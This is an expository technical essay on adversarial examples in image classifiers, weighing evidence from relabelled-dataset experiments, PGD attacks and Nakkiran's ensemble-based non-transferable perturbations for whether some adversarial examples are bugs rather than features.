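# Evidence that some adversarial examples are bugs rather than features

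## Adversarial examples and the claim that they are features

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while a person would still give it the original label. Most research concerns neural networks that classify images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs by amounts the eye can hardly detect, and AlexNet, a well-known image network, then classified a set of them as ostriches.

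Researchers have disagreed ever since about why this happens. Early explanations blamed the model. Szegedy and colleagues wrote of "blind spots", and others pointed to overfitting or the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the problem largely to the data. It argues that a network learns patterns that do predict the label, but that people don't see and a tiny change can erase or reverse. Its best evidence is one unusual experiment, which anyone who thinks that some adversarial examples are bugs has to account for.

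### How an attack works

A classifier takes the pixel values of an image, returns a score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to lower a loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low score. The gradient of the loss gives the direction of each adjustment. An attacker also uses the gradient of a loss, but holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

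The attacker works within a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed, commonly measured by L-infinity or L2 distance. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which for a CIFAR-10 image is the square root of the sum of all 3,072 squared differences. An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over the image allows a change of about 0.009 per value, a little over two brightness steps, but the attacker may also concentrate the change in a few pixels.

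The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case that it is about as strong as an attack can be if it uses only gradients. In its targeted form the attacker picks a target class t, different from the image's true class (the source class), and repeats one update:

x_next = Π( x_now − α · sign( ∇L(x_now, t) ) )

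Here L(x, t) is the loss when t is treated as the correct class, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixel values. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves by the step size α. The minus sign lowers the loss for t, which raises the model's score for that class. If a step carries the image outside the budget, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest permitted point. Mądry and colleagues wrote the untargeted version, which replaces t with the true label and the minus sign with a plus. With an L2 budget, the attacker uses the gradient rescaled to a fixed length instead of its sign.

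One step of the attack can be worked by hand on a small model. The "image" has three values, (0.50, 0.20, 0.70), and the model computes a score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.8, where a positive score means cat and a negative one means dog. The score is 1.00 − 0.60 + 0.70 − 0.80 = 0.30, so the answer is cat. The attacker wants dog and has an L-infinity budget of 0.1. The loss for "dog" rises with s, so its gradient has the signs (+, −, +), and one step against the gradient with α = 0.1 gives (0.40, 0.30, 0.60). The new score is 0.80 − 0.90 + 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.30, so the answer is now dog. No value has moved by more than 0.1, so the projection changes nothing. With α = 0.15, the projection would have pulled each value back to the same point.

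In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced this one-step attack and argued that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave so much like linear functions. In a linear model, the attack's effect grows with the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, coefficients of size 0.05 and a budget of 8/255, the attacker can shift the score by about 4.8, because every small change pushes it the same way. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift it by less than 0.1. Szegedy and colleagues had seen the same contrast on handwritten digits. Random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large left none. Real networks are not linear, so their gradient changes as the image changes, which is why PGD takes many small steps.

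An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, an effect known as transfer. In their digit experiments, Szegedy and colleagues made examples against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and fed them to a separate network with two layers of 100. The second network misclassified 20.3% of them. When they made examples against the second network instead, the first misclassified 6.6%. Larger random noise caused no errors in either. They also found transfer between networks trained on entirely separate sets of images. An accident of one training run should not produce this effect, so the cause has to be something the models share, and the most obvious candidate is the kind of data they were trained on.

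### What counts as a feature

Ilyas and colleagues turned this suspicion into definitions. They state them for two classes, with a label y that is either +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that takes an image and gives a number. It might measure how furry the animal looks, or something for which nobody has a word. For convenience they shift and scale each feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Then:

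- A feature is **useful** if it correlates with the true label on natural data: the average of y · f(x) is at least some ρ > 0.
- A feature is **robustly useful** if it still does so after the worst permitted change to every image. For each x, take the smallest value of y · f(x + δ) over all changes δ within the budget; the average of these values must be at least some γ > 0.
- A feature is **useful but non-robust** if it passes the first test with ρ clearly above zero, and fails the second for every γ, zero included.

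A feature that equals +1 on every cat and −1 on every dog is robust if the attacker's budget can move it by only 0.1, because y · f(x) falls from 1 to 0.9 in the worst case. A feature for which y · f(x) averages 0.2 also helps on ordinary images, but if the budget can move it by 0.5, the attacker can bring the average down to −0.3, making the feature evidence for the wrong class.

In this framework, a classifier computes a weighted sum of its features and predicts the class from the sign. Ordinary training rewards only correlation with the label, so it does not favor fur over an invisible pattern that predicts equally well. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definitions do not exactly match the intuitive idea of a feature, but the definitions are enough to make a prediction. If PGD works by reversing useful features, the perturbations alone should carry real information about the target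 class, and a network should be able to learn from them.

### The relabelled-dataset test

The experiment that checks this runs as follows on CIFAR-10:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the training images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class.
3. Use PGD to change the image until the classifier gives it the target class. Ilyas and colleagues took 100 steps of size 0.1 within an L2 budget of 0.5.
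4. Label the changed image with the target class and discard the true label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these pairs alone.
6. Measure its accuracy on ordinary, unaltered test images with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with the wrong labels. It has two versions. In D_rand, the target class is random, so what a person sees in the picture has nothing to do with the label. In D_det, each class takes the label of the next one on the list, and the last takes the label of the first, so every cat is labeled "deer" and every dog is labeled "frog".

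A network trained on D_rand reached 63.3% accuracy on the ordinary test images, and one trained on D_det reached 43.7%. Ordinary training gives 95.3%, and guessing gives 10%. Both networks therefore did much better than guessing, even though their training images were labelled incorrectly, except perhaps by accident.

Ilyas and colleagues checked that the result wasn't specific to one heavily used test set. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of similar images that other researchers collected later, the two networks scored 55% and 44%. They also repeated the experiment on a subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with its categories grouped into nine classes. Training on D_rand gave 87.9% accuracy and training on D_det gave 64.4%, against 96.6% for ordinary training. These figures are weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 results because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original categories. If the test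 set has equally many images per category, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%.

### Why fixed targets make the stricter test

A network trained on D_rand can still learn from robust features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain how in *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to critics by the same team, using the cat-and-dog feature above. Assigning labels at random reduces the feature's correlation with the label to zero, but PGD then shifts each image towards its assigned label and can move the feature by up to 0.1 in that direction. This creates a faint correlation that a network can learn. On clean test images the same feature has its full value of +1 or −1 and gives correct answers. The network's accuracy then comes from a robust feature and is not evidence about brittle ones.

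Some robust features leak into D_rand. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that they could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy from training on it.

D_det closes the loophole because its visible features point firmly to the wrong label. Every picture of a cat is labelled "deer", so cat-shaped ears predict "deer" well during training. PGD may reduce the ear feature from 1 to 0.9, but the feature still points to "deer". A network that learned from ears would call every test cat a deer, and its accuracy would fall towards zero, well below chance. To reach 43.7%, a network has to rely on something else, even though it could have learned the visible features.

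Two further measurements support this reading. The first scores the D_det network against shifted labels, so that "deer" counts as the right answer for a cat. The network is right on only 16.2% of test images, so it had clearly relied more on the brittle patterns than on the visible ones. For the second, a control, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt both datasets with perturbations from a robust model, one that had gone through adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels). Such a model relies far less on brittle patterns, and small perturbations seldom change its answers. Accuracy on the true labels was now 25.2% for D_rand and 5.8% for D_det, while the D_det network matched the shifted labels on 65.5% of test images. It had learned to label cats as deer, as expected when the perturbations carry little information of their own. The 25.2% is still well above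 guessing, as expected if D_rand leaks.

### Repetitions up to 2026

The result has held up. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and obtained accuracies of 62.0% for D_rand and 33.4% for D_det. The D_det accuracy is ten points below the original but still more than three times the rate of guessing, even though the visible features in that set-up push accuracy towards zero.

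The effect also appears in medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target version on five sets of medical images, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and no pretrained weights. All five results were well above chance. The new network reached 59.24% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained this way had accuracy at or near zero under attack, as one would expect of models that had learned mostly brittle patterns. Because the targets were random, some of the above-chance accuracy may come from leakage, and we can't tell how much without a D_det version.

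*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues, 2025) reports an even more impressive result, but it deserves less weight because the network had already been trained on other images. Using random targets on WaterBirds, a two-class set of bird pictures, the paper reports about 86% test accuracy, against 87.6% for ordinary training. The network already had useful features from its earlier training, so it did not have to learn them from the relabelled pictures.

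### The inference

Engstrom and colleagues explain why the experiment should fail if adversarial examples were only defects. Suppose a classifier relies heavily on a quantity that predicts nothing on new images. An attacker can flip the classifier's answers by slightly changing that quantity. A second network trained on the results would learn to rely on the same quantity and would do no better than chance on new images. In fact, the second network does much better than chance, so at least some of what PGD changes must be patterns that predict labels on natural images.

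Ilyas and colleagues trained five different architectures on D_det images made with a single one, ResNet-50. Weights cannot carry over between different architectures, so the experiment is good evidence that the perturbations do not work by copying the first network's weights into the second. ResNet-50's adversarial examples also more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images, as expected if adversarial examples transfer because two models have learned similar brittle features from similar data.

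PGD reverses useful features often enough for a new network to learn from the results, but this shows only that some perturbations reverse useful features, not how many do. Despite their paper's title, Ilyas and colleagues say in a footnote that vulnerability may have other sources, and Engstrom and colleagues list "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they did not mean to make. Both cite the counterexample in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), where the perturbations do not transfer between models and a new network cannot learn to classify from them.

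## What it means to call an adversarial example a bug

Ilyas and colleagues sort possible explanations for adversarial examples into two "worlds". In World 1, a model is sensitive to directions that predict nothing. An attack moves the image away from anything a camera would produce, in a direction where the model happens to behave badly. In World 2, a model relies on patterns that help it classify natural images, and an attack reverses them. Engstrom and colleagues call this contrast "sensitivity vs reliance". They note that World 1 would be good news, because better training with less overfitting might be enough to make models robust. In World 2, even a model without defects would be vulnerable, because the weakness comes from patterns it learned correctly.

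### A bug in two coordinates

Their cartoon of World 1 is a classifier that puts a large weight on a coordinate with no predictive value for natural images. It is easy to put numbers on this. Suppose an image has only two values. The first, x₁, is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. The second, x₂, is +0.01 or −0.01, as if by the toss of a coin, whatever the animal. The classifier computes

s = x₁ + 50·x₂

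and answers "cat" if s is positive and "dog" if it is negative. On natural images the second term is +0.5 or −0.5, too small to outweigh the first, so the classifier is always right.

A cat with x₂ = 0.01 has a score of 1.5. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.05 lowers x₂ to −0.04. The score falls to 1 − 2 = −1, and the answer becomes "dog". If the attacker had used the whole budget to lower x₁ instead, the score would still have been 1.45.

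A second classifier could learn nothing useful from such images. Suppose the attacker picks target classes at random, raises x₂ by 0.05 for "cat" and lowers it by 0.05 for "dog", and labels each image with its target. Every image labelled "cat" then has a positive x₂, every image labelled "dog" has a negative one, and x₁ has no relation to the label. The second classifier learns to predict the label from the sign of x₂, so on natural images it is right only half the time, no better than chance.

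One change to the data turns this into World 2. Let x₂ be +0.01 for 80% of cats and −0.01 for 80% of dogs. The first classifier is unchanged, still perfectly accurate and still vulnerable to the same attack. But the second classifier, which again uses the sign of x₂, is now right on 80% of natural images. By the 2019 definitions, x₂ has become a useful, non-robust feature, because when it is rescaled to +1 and −1, its average agreement with the label is 0.6, and the attacker can reduce that to −4.4. Nobody could tell the two cases apart by studying only the classifier and the altered image, because the difference is in how x₂ relates to the label across the data.

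Overfitting is one reason training might leave a large weight on a useless coordinate. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, showed that a linear classifier can tilt its boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary. The tilt barely reduces accuracy (the factor of 50 above doesn't reduce it at all), and it can bring the boundary arbitrarily close to the images. In their experiments, the strongest adversarial examples appeared when they trained with little regularisation (a penalty on large weights), and a suitable amount of regularisation prevented them.

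Adversarial examples can also arise without overfitting. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) study small networks whose training data have no variation in some directions. With suitably chosen axes, some coordinates are zero in every training image. Each training step changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input value it multiplies, so the weights on those coordinates keep their random starting values. The trained network therefore stays sensitive to directions in which the training data never vary. Melamed and colleagues prove that a small push in these directions changes the network's classification, and that the same push works for many images. Smaller starting weights or stronger regularisation reduce the effect.

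Real photographs fit this description only roughly. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions hold 95% of the variance, but the others still hold the remaining 5%. The proof also guarantees a flipped answer only when there are far more empty directions than hidden units. With 3,072 inputs, the stated condition can hold only for networks with fewer than ten hidden units. The proof is therefore good evidence for a mechanism but weak evidence about how much that mechanism contributes to the vulnerability of a large image network.

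### Four senses of "bug"

People who call an adversarial example a bug may mean any of four things:

- It carries no predictive signal, as in World 1.
- It is peculiar to one trained model.
- The cause is training, for instance overfitting, rather than the data.
- It appears under only one learning paradigm, which is the kind of training objective, such as predicting labels or filling in missing parts of an image.

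Crawford and colleagues combine two meanings of "bug". They define adversarial bugs as adversarial examples that do not rely on adding or removing features of the data, and describe them as apparent blind spots of one particular set of weights. Engstrom and colleagues use the word for vulnerability that comes from overfitting or from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

The idea about learning paradigms comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), in which a feature is a filter that turns one image into another, keeping some of its content. To measure how useful a feature is under one paradigm, Li and colleagues use that paradigm to train a network on the filtered images, put a linear classifier on top, and record its accuracy. A feature's cross-paradigm usefulness is its lowest score under any of the paradigms. Because some paradigms give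 lower accuracy even on ordinary images, they also divide each score by the same paradigm's accuracy on unfiltered images. A feature that retained 90% of the usual accuracy under supervised classification and 15% under masked-image modelling (the filling-in task) would get 15%. Li and colleagues call features like this "paradigm-wise shortcuts".

These four properties often occur together, but they don't have to. Suppose x₂ matches the label in one training set by coincidence. Every model trained on that set may come to rely on x₂, and the same perturbation would then fool them all. The perturbation isn't specific to one model, even though x₂ doesn't help predict the labels of new images.

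Adversarial examples can also fail to transfer between models even when they exploit genuine features. For example, a dataset might contain a hundred weak but genuine brittle patterns, and each model might learn a different one depending on its random starting weights. Reversing one model's pattern would not fool the others, but a new network could still learn something true about the data from the perturbations.

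An adversarial perturbation can lack signal even when training did not cause it. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that untrained networks with random weights have adversarial examples. The change needed is smaller than the image by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs, or about 55 for an image the size of CIFAR-10's. Because the weights have not been fitted to any data, the perturbation carries no signal and there has been no overfitting.

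Training can also cause a weakness that many models share. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies data that fall into clusters with widely separated centres. A robust two-layer network exists for such data, so training is responsible if the network it produces is not robust. Gradient flow, an idealised form of ordinary training with infinitely small steps, leads to a network that classifies new data well but can be fooled by much smaller changes than the robust network withstands. The same perturbation works across test inputs and transfers between networks trained this way, because it depends only on the distribution of the data.

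A pattern can also be a bug only in the sense that it is useful under just one paradigm. Li and colleagues compare brittle features to backdoor patterns, which are meaningless marks that an attacker plants in training images so that a model links them to a label. Suppose one corner pixel is slightly brighter in every photograph of a cat. Supervised classifiers will readily learn this, but a network that learns by filling in missing patches gains almost nothing from it. The pixel is not a bug in any other sense, because it is in the data, it predicts the label, and any number of supervised models can share it.

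The most useful definition is the one based on signal, under which a bug is an adversarial example that works without changing any useful feature of the data. This definition separates World 1 from World 2, and researchers can test for it by training a new network on relabelled adversarial images. Failure to transfer is then evidence of a bug rather than part of the definition. The line between bugs and features need not be sharp, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum. For example, if a classifier puts equal weight on a useless coordinate and a weakly predictive one, an L2 attack will change both equally, and each will contribute half of the shift in the score.

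### The objection that every dataset has brittle features

This definition of a bug depends on what counts as a useful feature. Nakkiran considers the 2019 definition by Ilyas and colleagues vacuous, arguing that under it every data distribution has non-robust features, because each robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data.

The proof is short for digital photographs, whose values come in whole brightness steps of 1/255. Take a robust feature f that is +1 on every cat and −1 on every dog, and that the attacker's budget can move by only 0.1. Define a new feature f′ as follows:

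- f′(x) = f(x) if every value in x is a whole number of steps;
- f′(x) = −f(x) otherwise.

On real photographs f′ and f are identical, so f′ is exactly as useful as f. If the attacker shifts a single value in a picture of a cat by half a step, about 0.002, f is still at least 0.9, so f′ is at most −0.9. A change far too small to see has flipped the sign of f′, so f′ is a useful, non-robust feature.

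Tanay and Griffin describe a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative, and is right on irrational numbers but wrong on rational ones. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier almost never makes a mistake. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every number, and the classifier mislabels them.

The same idea gives a general proof. Let Z be a set of points that has probability zero under the data distribution and contains points arbitrarily close to every image. Such a set always exists, because the set of all points with rational coordinates has uncountably many non-overlapping shifts, and at most countably many of these can have positive probability. Let f′ equal −f on Z and f everywhere else. Then f and f′ have the same mean, variance and correlation with the label. Suppose that y·f still averages γ > 0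 under the worst permitted changes. The attacker can move any image to a nearby point of Z, where y·f′ is the negative of y·f, so y·f′ averages −γ or less under attack.

The definition allows any function, even f′, which no one expects a real network to compute. So we learn nothing about a dataset from the statement "this dataset has non-robust features" until someone limits which functions count. Crawford and colleagues require a feature to correlate with the data distribution, but f′ meets that condition too.

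Other researchers limit which functions count as features. Mouton and colleagues count only those that a trained network has learned. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) observes that most work treats the activations of a network's neurons as features, usually those in the last layer before the output, although the formal definitions don't require it. The paper derives features from the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical object that approximates how very wide networks learn. Either choice excludes a function that jumps the way f′ does, but it also makes brittle features a joint property of the data and a kind of learner, rather than of the data alone.

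### Goh's mixed feature

There is a less exotic problem with the definition. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked at linear features, which are weighted sums of the pixel values. If a is the list of weights and σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the data, then under an L2 budget ε

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · ‖a‖ / σ,

where ‖a‖ is the Euclidean length of a. A linear feature is therefore brittle if its weights are large compared with how much the weighted sum varies between natural images.

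Goh applied this to images of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10, using the data's main directions of variation as the features. The less robust directions were also less useful, and none was clearly both useful and non-robust. Goh then constructed useful, non-robust features in two ways. The first adds up many non-robust directions that each predict very little, which comes closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The second combines one robust, useful direction with one non-robust, useless direction. This combination also counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although neither direction is one on its own.

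The World 1 classifier from earlier is a blend of this kind. If we treat its whole score, x₁ + 50·x₂, as one feature, with x₂ again pure chance, its standard deviation is about 1.12, so its usefulness is 1/1.12, or 0.89. Its weight vector has length about 50, so a budget of 0.05 subtracts 0.05 × 50/1.12, or about 2.24, from that usefulness, leaving a robust usefulness of −1.34. The 2019 definition therefore counts a textbook bug as a non-robust feature.

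Engstrom and colleagues accept that their framework permits this, but reply that their experiment rules it out. Their argument rests on D_det, the relabelled dataset in which every image of a given class gets the same wrong label. Suppose PGD had worked only by flipping the useless part of mixed features. In the two-coordinate example, every cat would be labelled "dog", with x₁ still at +1 and x₂ pushed below zero. A new classifier could learn that a positive x₁ means "dog", which is wrong on every natural image, or that a negative x₂ means "dog", which is right half the time. Neither rule beats chance, but the real network trained on D_det did far better. The brittle twin f′ fails to explain that result for the same reason, because a half-step shift leaves the original feature in place with the wrong label attached.

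This is a good reply, and Ilyas and colleagues are right that their experiments support a stronger statement than their definitions express. But the result shows only that mixed features can't be the whole explanation, not how common they are. Goh was surprised that the experiment could separate the two kinds of feature at all, and said that finding a concise definition that separates them is an open problem.

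### What the 2019 team did not claim

Ilyas and colleagues wrote that adversarial vulnerability is "a direct result" of sensitivity to features that generalise well, and many readers took this to rule out any other cause. Engstrom and colleagues later listed two "non-claims" to correct that impression.

Ilyas et al. titled their paper "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features," but they did not mean that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They cite several theoretical papers proving that they can be, with causes such as overfitting to a finite sample. Their thesis is that fixing bugs will not end the problem as long as models also use brittle features. Nakkiran's position is compatible with this, since he holds that real networks have both kinds of adversarial example.

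They also did not mean that the dataset is the only cause. A dataset may contain a useful but brittle pattern that a given model never learns, and they allow that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the patterns responsible for the vulnerability. This is more cautious than the original paper, which said that the vulnerability does not stem from a specific model class or training method. Its evidence was a "robustified" training set, whose images retained mainly the features that an adversarially trained model uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a somewhat robust network, so ordinary training does not produce fragile networks from every dataset.

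However, changing the data in this way gives only limited robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy under attack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training itself.

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, use clustered data like those of Frei and colleagues but change the network's activation function. Training on such data produces a vulnerable network with the standard activation function, ReLU, which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. Min and Vidal prove that with a polynomial version of ReLU, gradient flow reaches a network that is both accurate and robust. The choice of activation function can therefore determine whether a network trained on this kind of data is vulnerable.

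## Perturbations that fool one model and teach nothing to others

If some adversarial examples are bugs in this sense, a researcher should be able to make them on purpose. They would fool the model under attack, but a new network trained on them would learn nothing that helps with natural images. Nakkiran found a way to make such examples from almost every CIFAR-10 image he attacked.

Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that he was sceptical of the 2019 result at first, but then repeated the D_det experiment with ordinary PGD and found that it worked easily under many different settings. He produced his counterexample by changing the attack.

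### An attack that spares the other models

Nakkiran suspected that an ordinary PGD step combines changes to real features of the data with changes that exploit only the quirks of one network. For example, if the attacker wants a picture of a dog to be classified as a plane, the gradient may change a real feature by making the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky.

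To isolate the quirks, he trained an ensemble, which is a set of further networks for the same task that start from different random weights. His attack looks for a change that moves the attacked model to the target class while the ensemble continues to give the true class. With f for the attacked model, f_i for the members of the ensemble, t for the target class and y for the true class, it minimises

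L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y)

Nakkiran calls this the "disentangled loss". The update is the PGD update with one extra term:

x_next = Π( x_now − α · [ ∇L(f, x_now, t) + average over i of ∇L(f_i, x_now, y) ] )

As in ordinary PGD, an L-infinity attack uses only the signs of the bracketed expression, and an L2 attack rescales it to a fixed length.

A small linear example shows what the extra term does. Suppose an image has thirteen values, and a positive score means cat while a negative one means dog. Every model gives the first value, x₁, a weight of 4, because x₁ distinguishes cats from dogs. Each model also gives a weight of 3 to one other value, which is unrelated to the animal and which no other model uses. That value is x₂ for the attacked model, x₃ to x₁₂ for the ten members of the ensemble (one each), and x₁₃ for a fresh model outside the ensemble. Take a cat with x₁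 = 0.3 and zeros everywhere else, so that every model's score is 1.2, and give the attacker an L2 budget of 0.5. To keep the sums easy, let the loss for "dog" be the score and the loss for "cat" be minus the score.

Ordinary PGD follows the attacked model's gradient, which is 4 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. A step of length 0.5 lowers x₁ by 0.4 and x₂ by 0.3. The attacked model's score falls to −1.3, so its answer becomes "dog". The fresh model's score falls to −0.4, so the attack transfers.

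The ensemble term's gradient is −4 for x₁, because all ten members use x₁, but only −0.3 for each of x₃ to x₁₂, because just one member uses each of these. Adding this to the earlier gradient cancels the entries for x₁ and leaves the 3 for x₂. A step of length 0.5 lowers x₂ by 0.48 and raises each of the ten other values by about 0.05. The attacked model's score falls to −0.23, so it still outputs "dog". The fresh model uses none of the altered values, so its score stays at 1.2 and it still outputs "cat".

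The attack's success depends on the size of the ensemble. With only one member, that member's private value would take up as much of the budget as x₂. The attack would then lower x₂ by only 0.35 and fail, leaving the attacked model's score at 0.14.

In a real network the cancellation is less exact. Nakkiran used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, whose gradient is close to zero when a model is confident of the right answer. The ensemble is usually confident of the true class at the first step, so it contributes almost nothing to the gradient and the attack begins much like ordinary PGD. Once the perturbation starts to mislead the ensemble, the ensemble's loss rises and its gradient counteracts that effect.

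Nakkiran also mentions a more direct method, which subtracts the ensemble's gradient for the target class from the attacked model's. He found that this works well for small perturbation budgets, but that the disentangled loss is easier to optimise for larger ones. This is probably because the subtracted loss has no minimum. It can keep falling as the ensemble assigns less and less probability to "plane", even if the attacked model still classifies the image as a dog. The disentangled loss approaches its minimum of zero only if the attacked model classifies the image as a plane and every member of the ensemble classifies it as a dog.

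### Almost no transfer

Nakkiran attacked a ResNet18, a common image network with 18 layers, and used ten more ResNet18s as the ensemble. Each attack took ten steps. He limited L-infinity perturbations to 8/255, with steps of 2/255, and L2 perturbations to 2.5, with steps of 0.5. He then tested the images on a newly trained ResNet18 outside the ensemble. He used the same kind of perturbations in the separate relabelled-dataset test.

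| Attack | Attacked model gives target class | Fresh model gives target class | Network trained on relabelled images: accuracy on true labels | The same network: accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| PGD with ensemble term, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| PGD with ensemble term, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

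The ensemble term lowered the attack's success rate against its own target by about one percentage point and removed nearly all of the transfer. Even the remaining 0.8% may overstate the transfer. A network that is right on 95% of ordinary images gives any particular wrong class about 0.6% of the time, so the fresh model would have produced some of these answers without any attack. The 1.7% for L2 attacks is further above that level, which suggests that a little shared signal remained.

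The loss explicitly protects the ten members of the ensemble, so their resistance to the attack would be expected. The fresh model, however, played no part in the attack, and Nakkiran remarks that its resistance is perhaps surprising. It means that ten networks were enough to identify most of what an eleventh would have in common with the attacked model.

But the eleventh network had the same architecture and training data as the other ten. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, point out that nobody knew whether Nakkiran's method would work between different architectures. They tried a similar reversed loss on ResNet50, VGG16 and DenseNet121. Their attacks were untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success, and they set a large perturbation limit of 32 brightness steps to encourage transfer.

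Images from an ordinary attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet50 also fooled a VGG16 74.8% of the time. Adding the same VGG16 to the attack's loss reduced this to 1.2%, but that is weak evidence about unseen models, because the attack could use VGG16's own gradients. Runs that used a stand-in for VGG16 in the loss are more informative. The images fooled the original VGG16 5.8% of the time when the stand-in was another VGG16, 41.8% with the smaller VGG11, 30.7% with the larger VGG19, and 20.0% with both VGG11 and VGG19.

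On ImageNet, the protection was much weaker. Even a stand-in of the same architecture left VGG16 with a 26.3% error rate, compared with 50.3% for the ordinary attack. Wang and colleagues made these stand-ins by resetting a network's last layer and retraining it, so they may have resembled the protected model more than an independently trained network would.

A perturbation that doesn't fool an ensemble may therefore still fool networks outside it. If VGG networks learn a feature that ResNets miss, an ensemble of ResNets cannot remove it from the perturbation. These experiments used one or two stand-in models rather than ten, so they don't show how well Nakkiran's full method would work across architectures. But they do give reason not to assume that his 0.8% transfer rate holds for every network.

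Low transfer rates don't show whether the perturbations contain useful features, because a perturbation that uses a genuine pattern also fails to transfer if only one model has learned that pattern. Answering that question requires the second half of Nakkiran's experiment, in which a new network trains on the perturbed images.

### A new network learns only the wrong labels

Nakkiran rebuilt D_det with his own perturbations, again labeling every cat "deer". A network trained on images perturbed with standard L-infinity PGD reached 23.7% accuracy on the true labels of ordinary test images. Adding the ensemble term lowered this to 2.5%. For L2 attacks, accuracy fell from 33.2% to 2.8%.

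If a network learns nothing from the perturbations in D_det, it should score below chance (10%) on the true labels, because it learns to call cats "deer", which is correct only under the shifted labels. Nakkiran's network scored 75.9% on the shifted labels after L-infinity attacks and 70.8% after L2 attacks.

Nakkiran's perturbations apparently taught the network nothing about the real classes, whereas ordinary ones did. After Nakkiran's L-infinity attacks, the network gave something other than the shifted label on 24.1% of test images. An even spread of those answers over the other nine classes would give the true class 2.7%, and it got 2.5%. For L2 attacks, the corresponding figures are 3.2% and 2.8%. After ordinary PGD, an even spread would give the true class 6.6% and 8.1% for the two attack types, but it got 23.7% and 33.2%.

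### Could useful features still be hiding?

This inference has a gap because the ensemble term both removes evidence for the target class and rewards any change that raises the ensemble's confidence in the true class. In the linear example, it raised the private value of every ensemble member, so their scores rose slightly above 1.2. In a real photograph of a cat, it might strengthen brittle cat patterns that all networks use. A perturbation could then contain both a genuine deer pattern and a stronger cat pattern.

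*Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) separates cases where a second model makes the same mistake as the attacked model from cases where it makes a different one. Most of the mistakes were the same, as one would expect if the models share brittle features. Yet on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, about 20% of one-step targeted attacks led to different mistakes even when the two networks had the same architecture and starting weights. Larger perturbations did not reduce this rate.

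They argue that an adversarial example can contain brittle features of several classes, and that models weight these features differently. They think this can also largely explain Nakkiran's result. Suppose the attacked model gives a brittle deer pattern a weight of 3 and a brittle cat pattern 1, while every other model does the reverse. Adding equal amounts of both patterns to a photograph moves the attacked model towards "deer" and the others towards "cat". The attack fools only one model, but it is not a bug, because it uses a real feature of deer.

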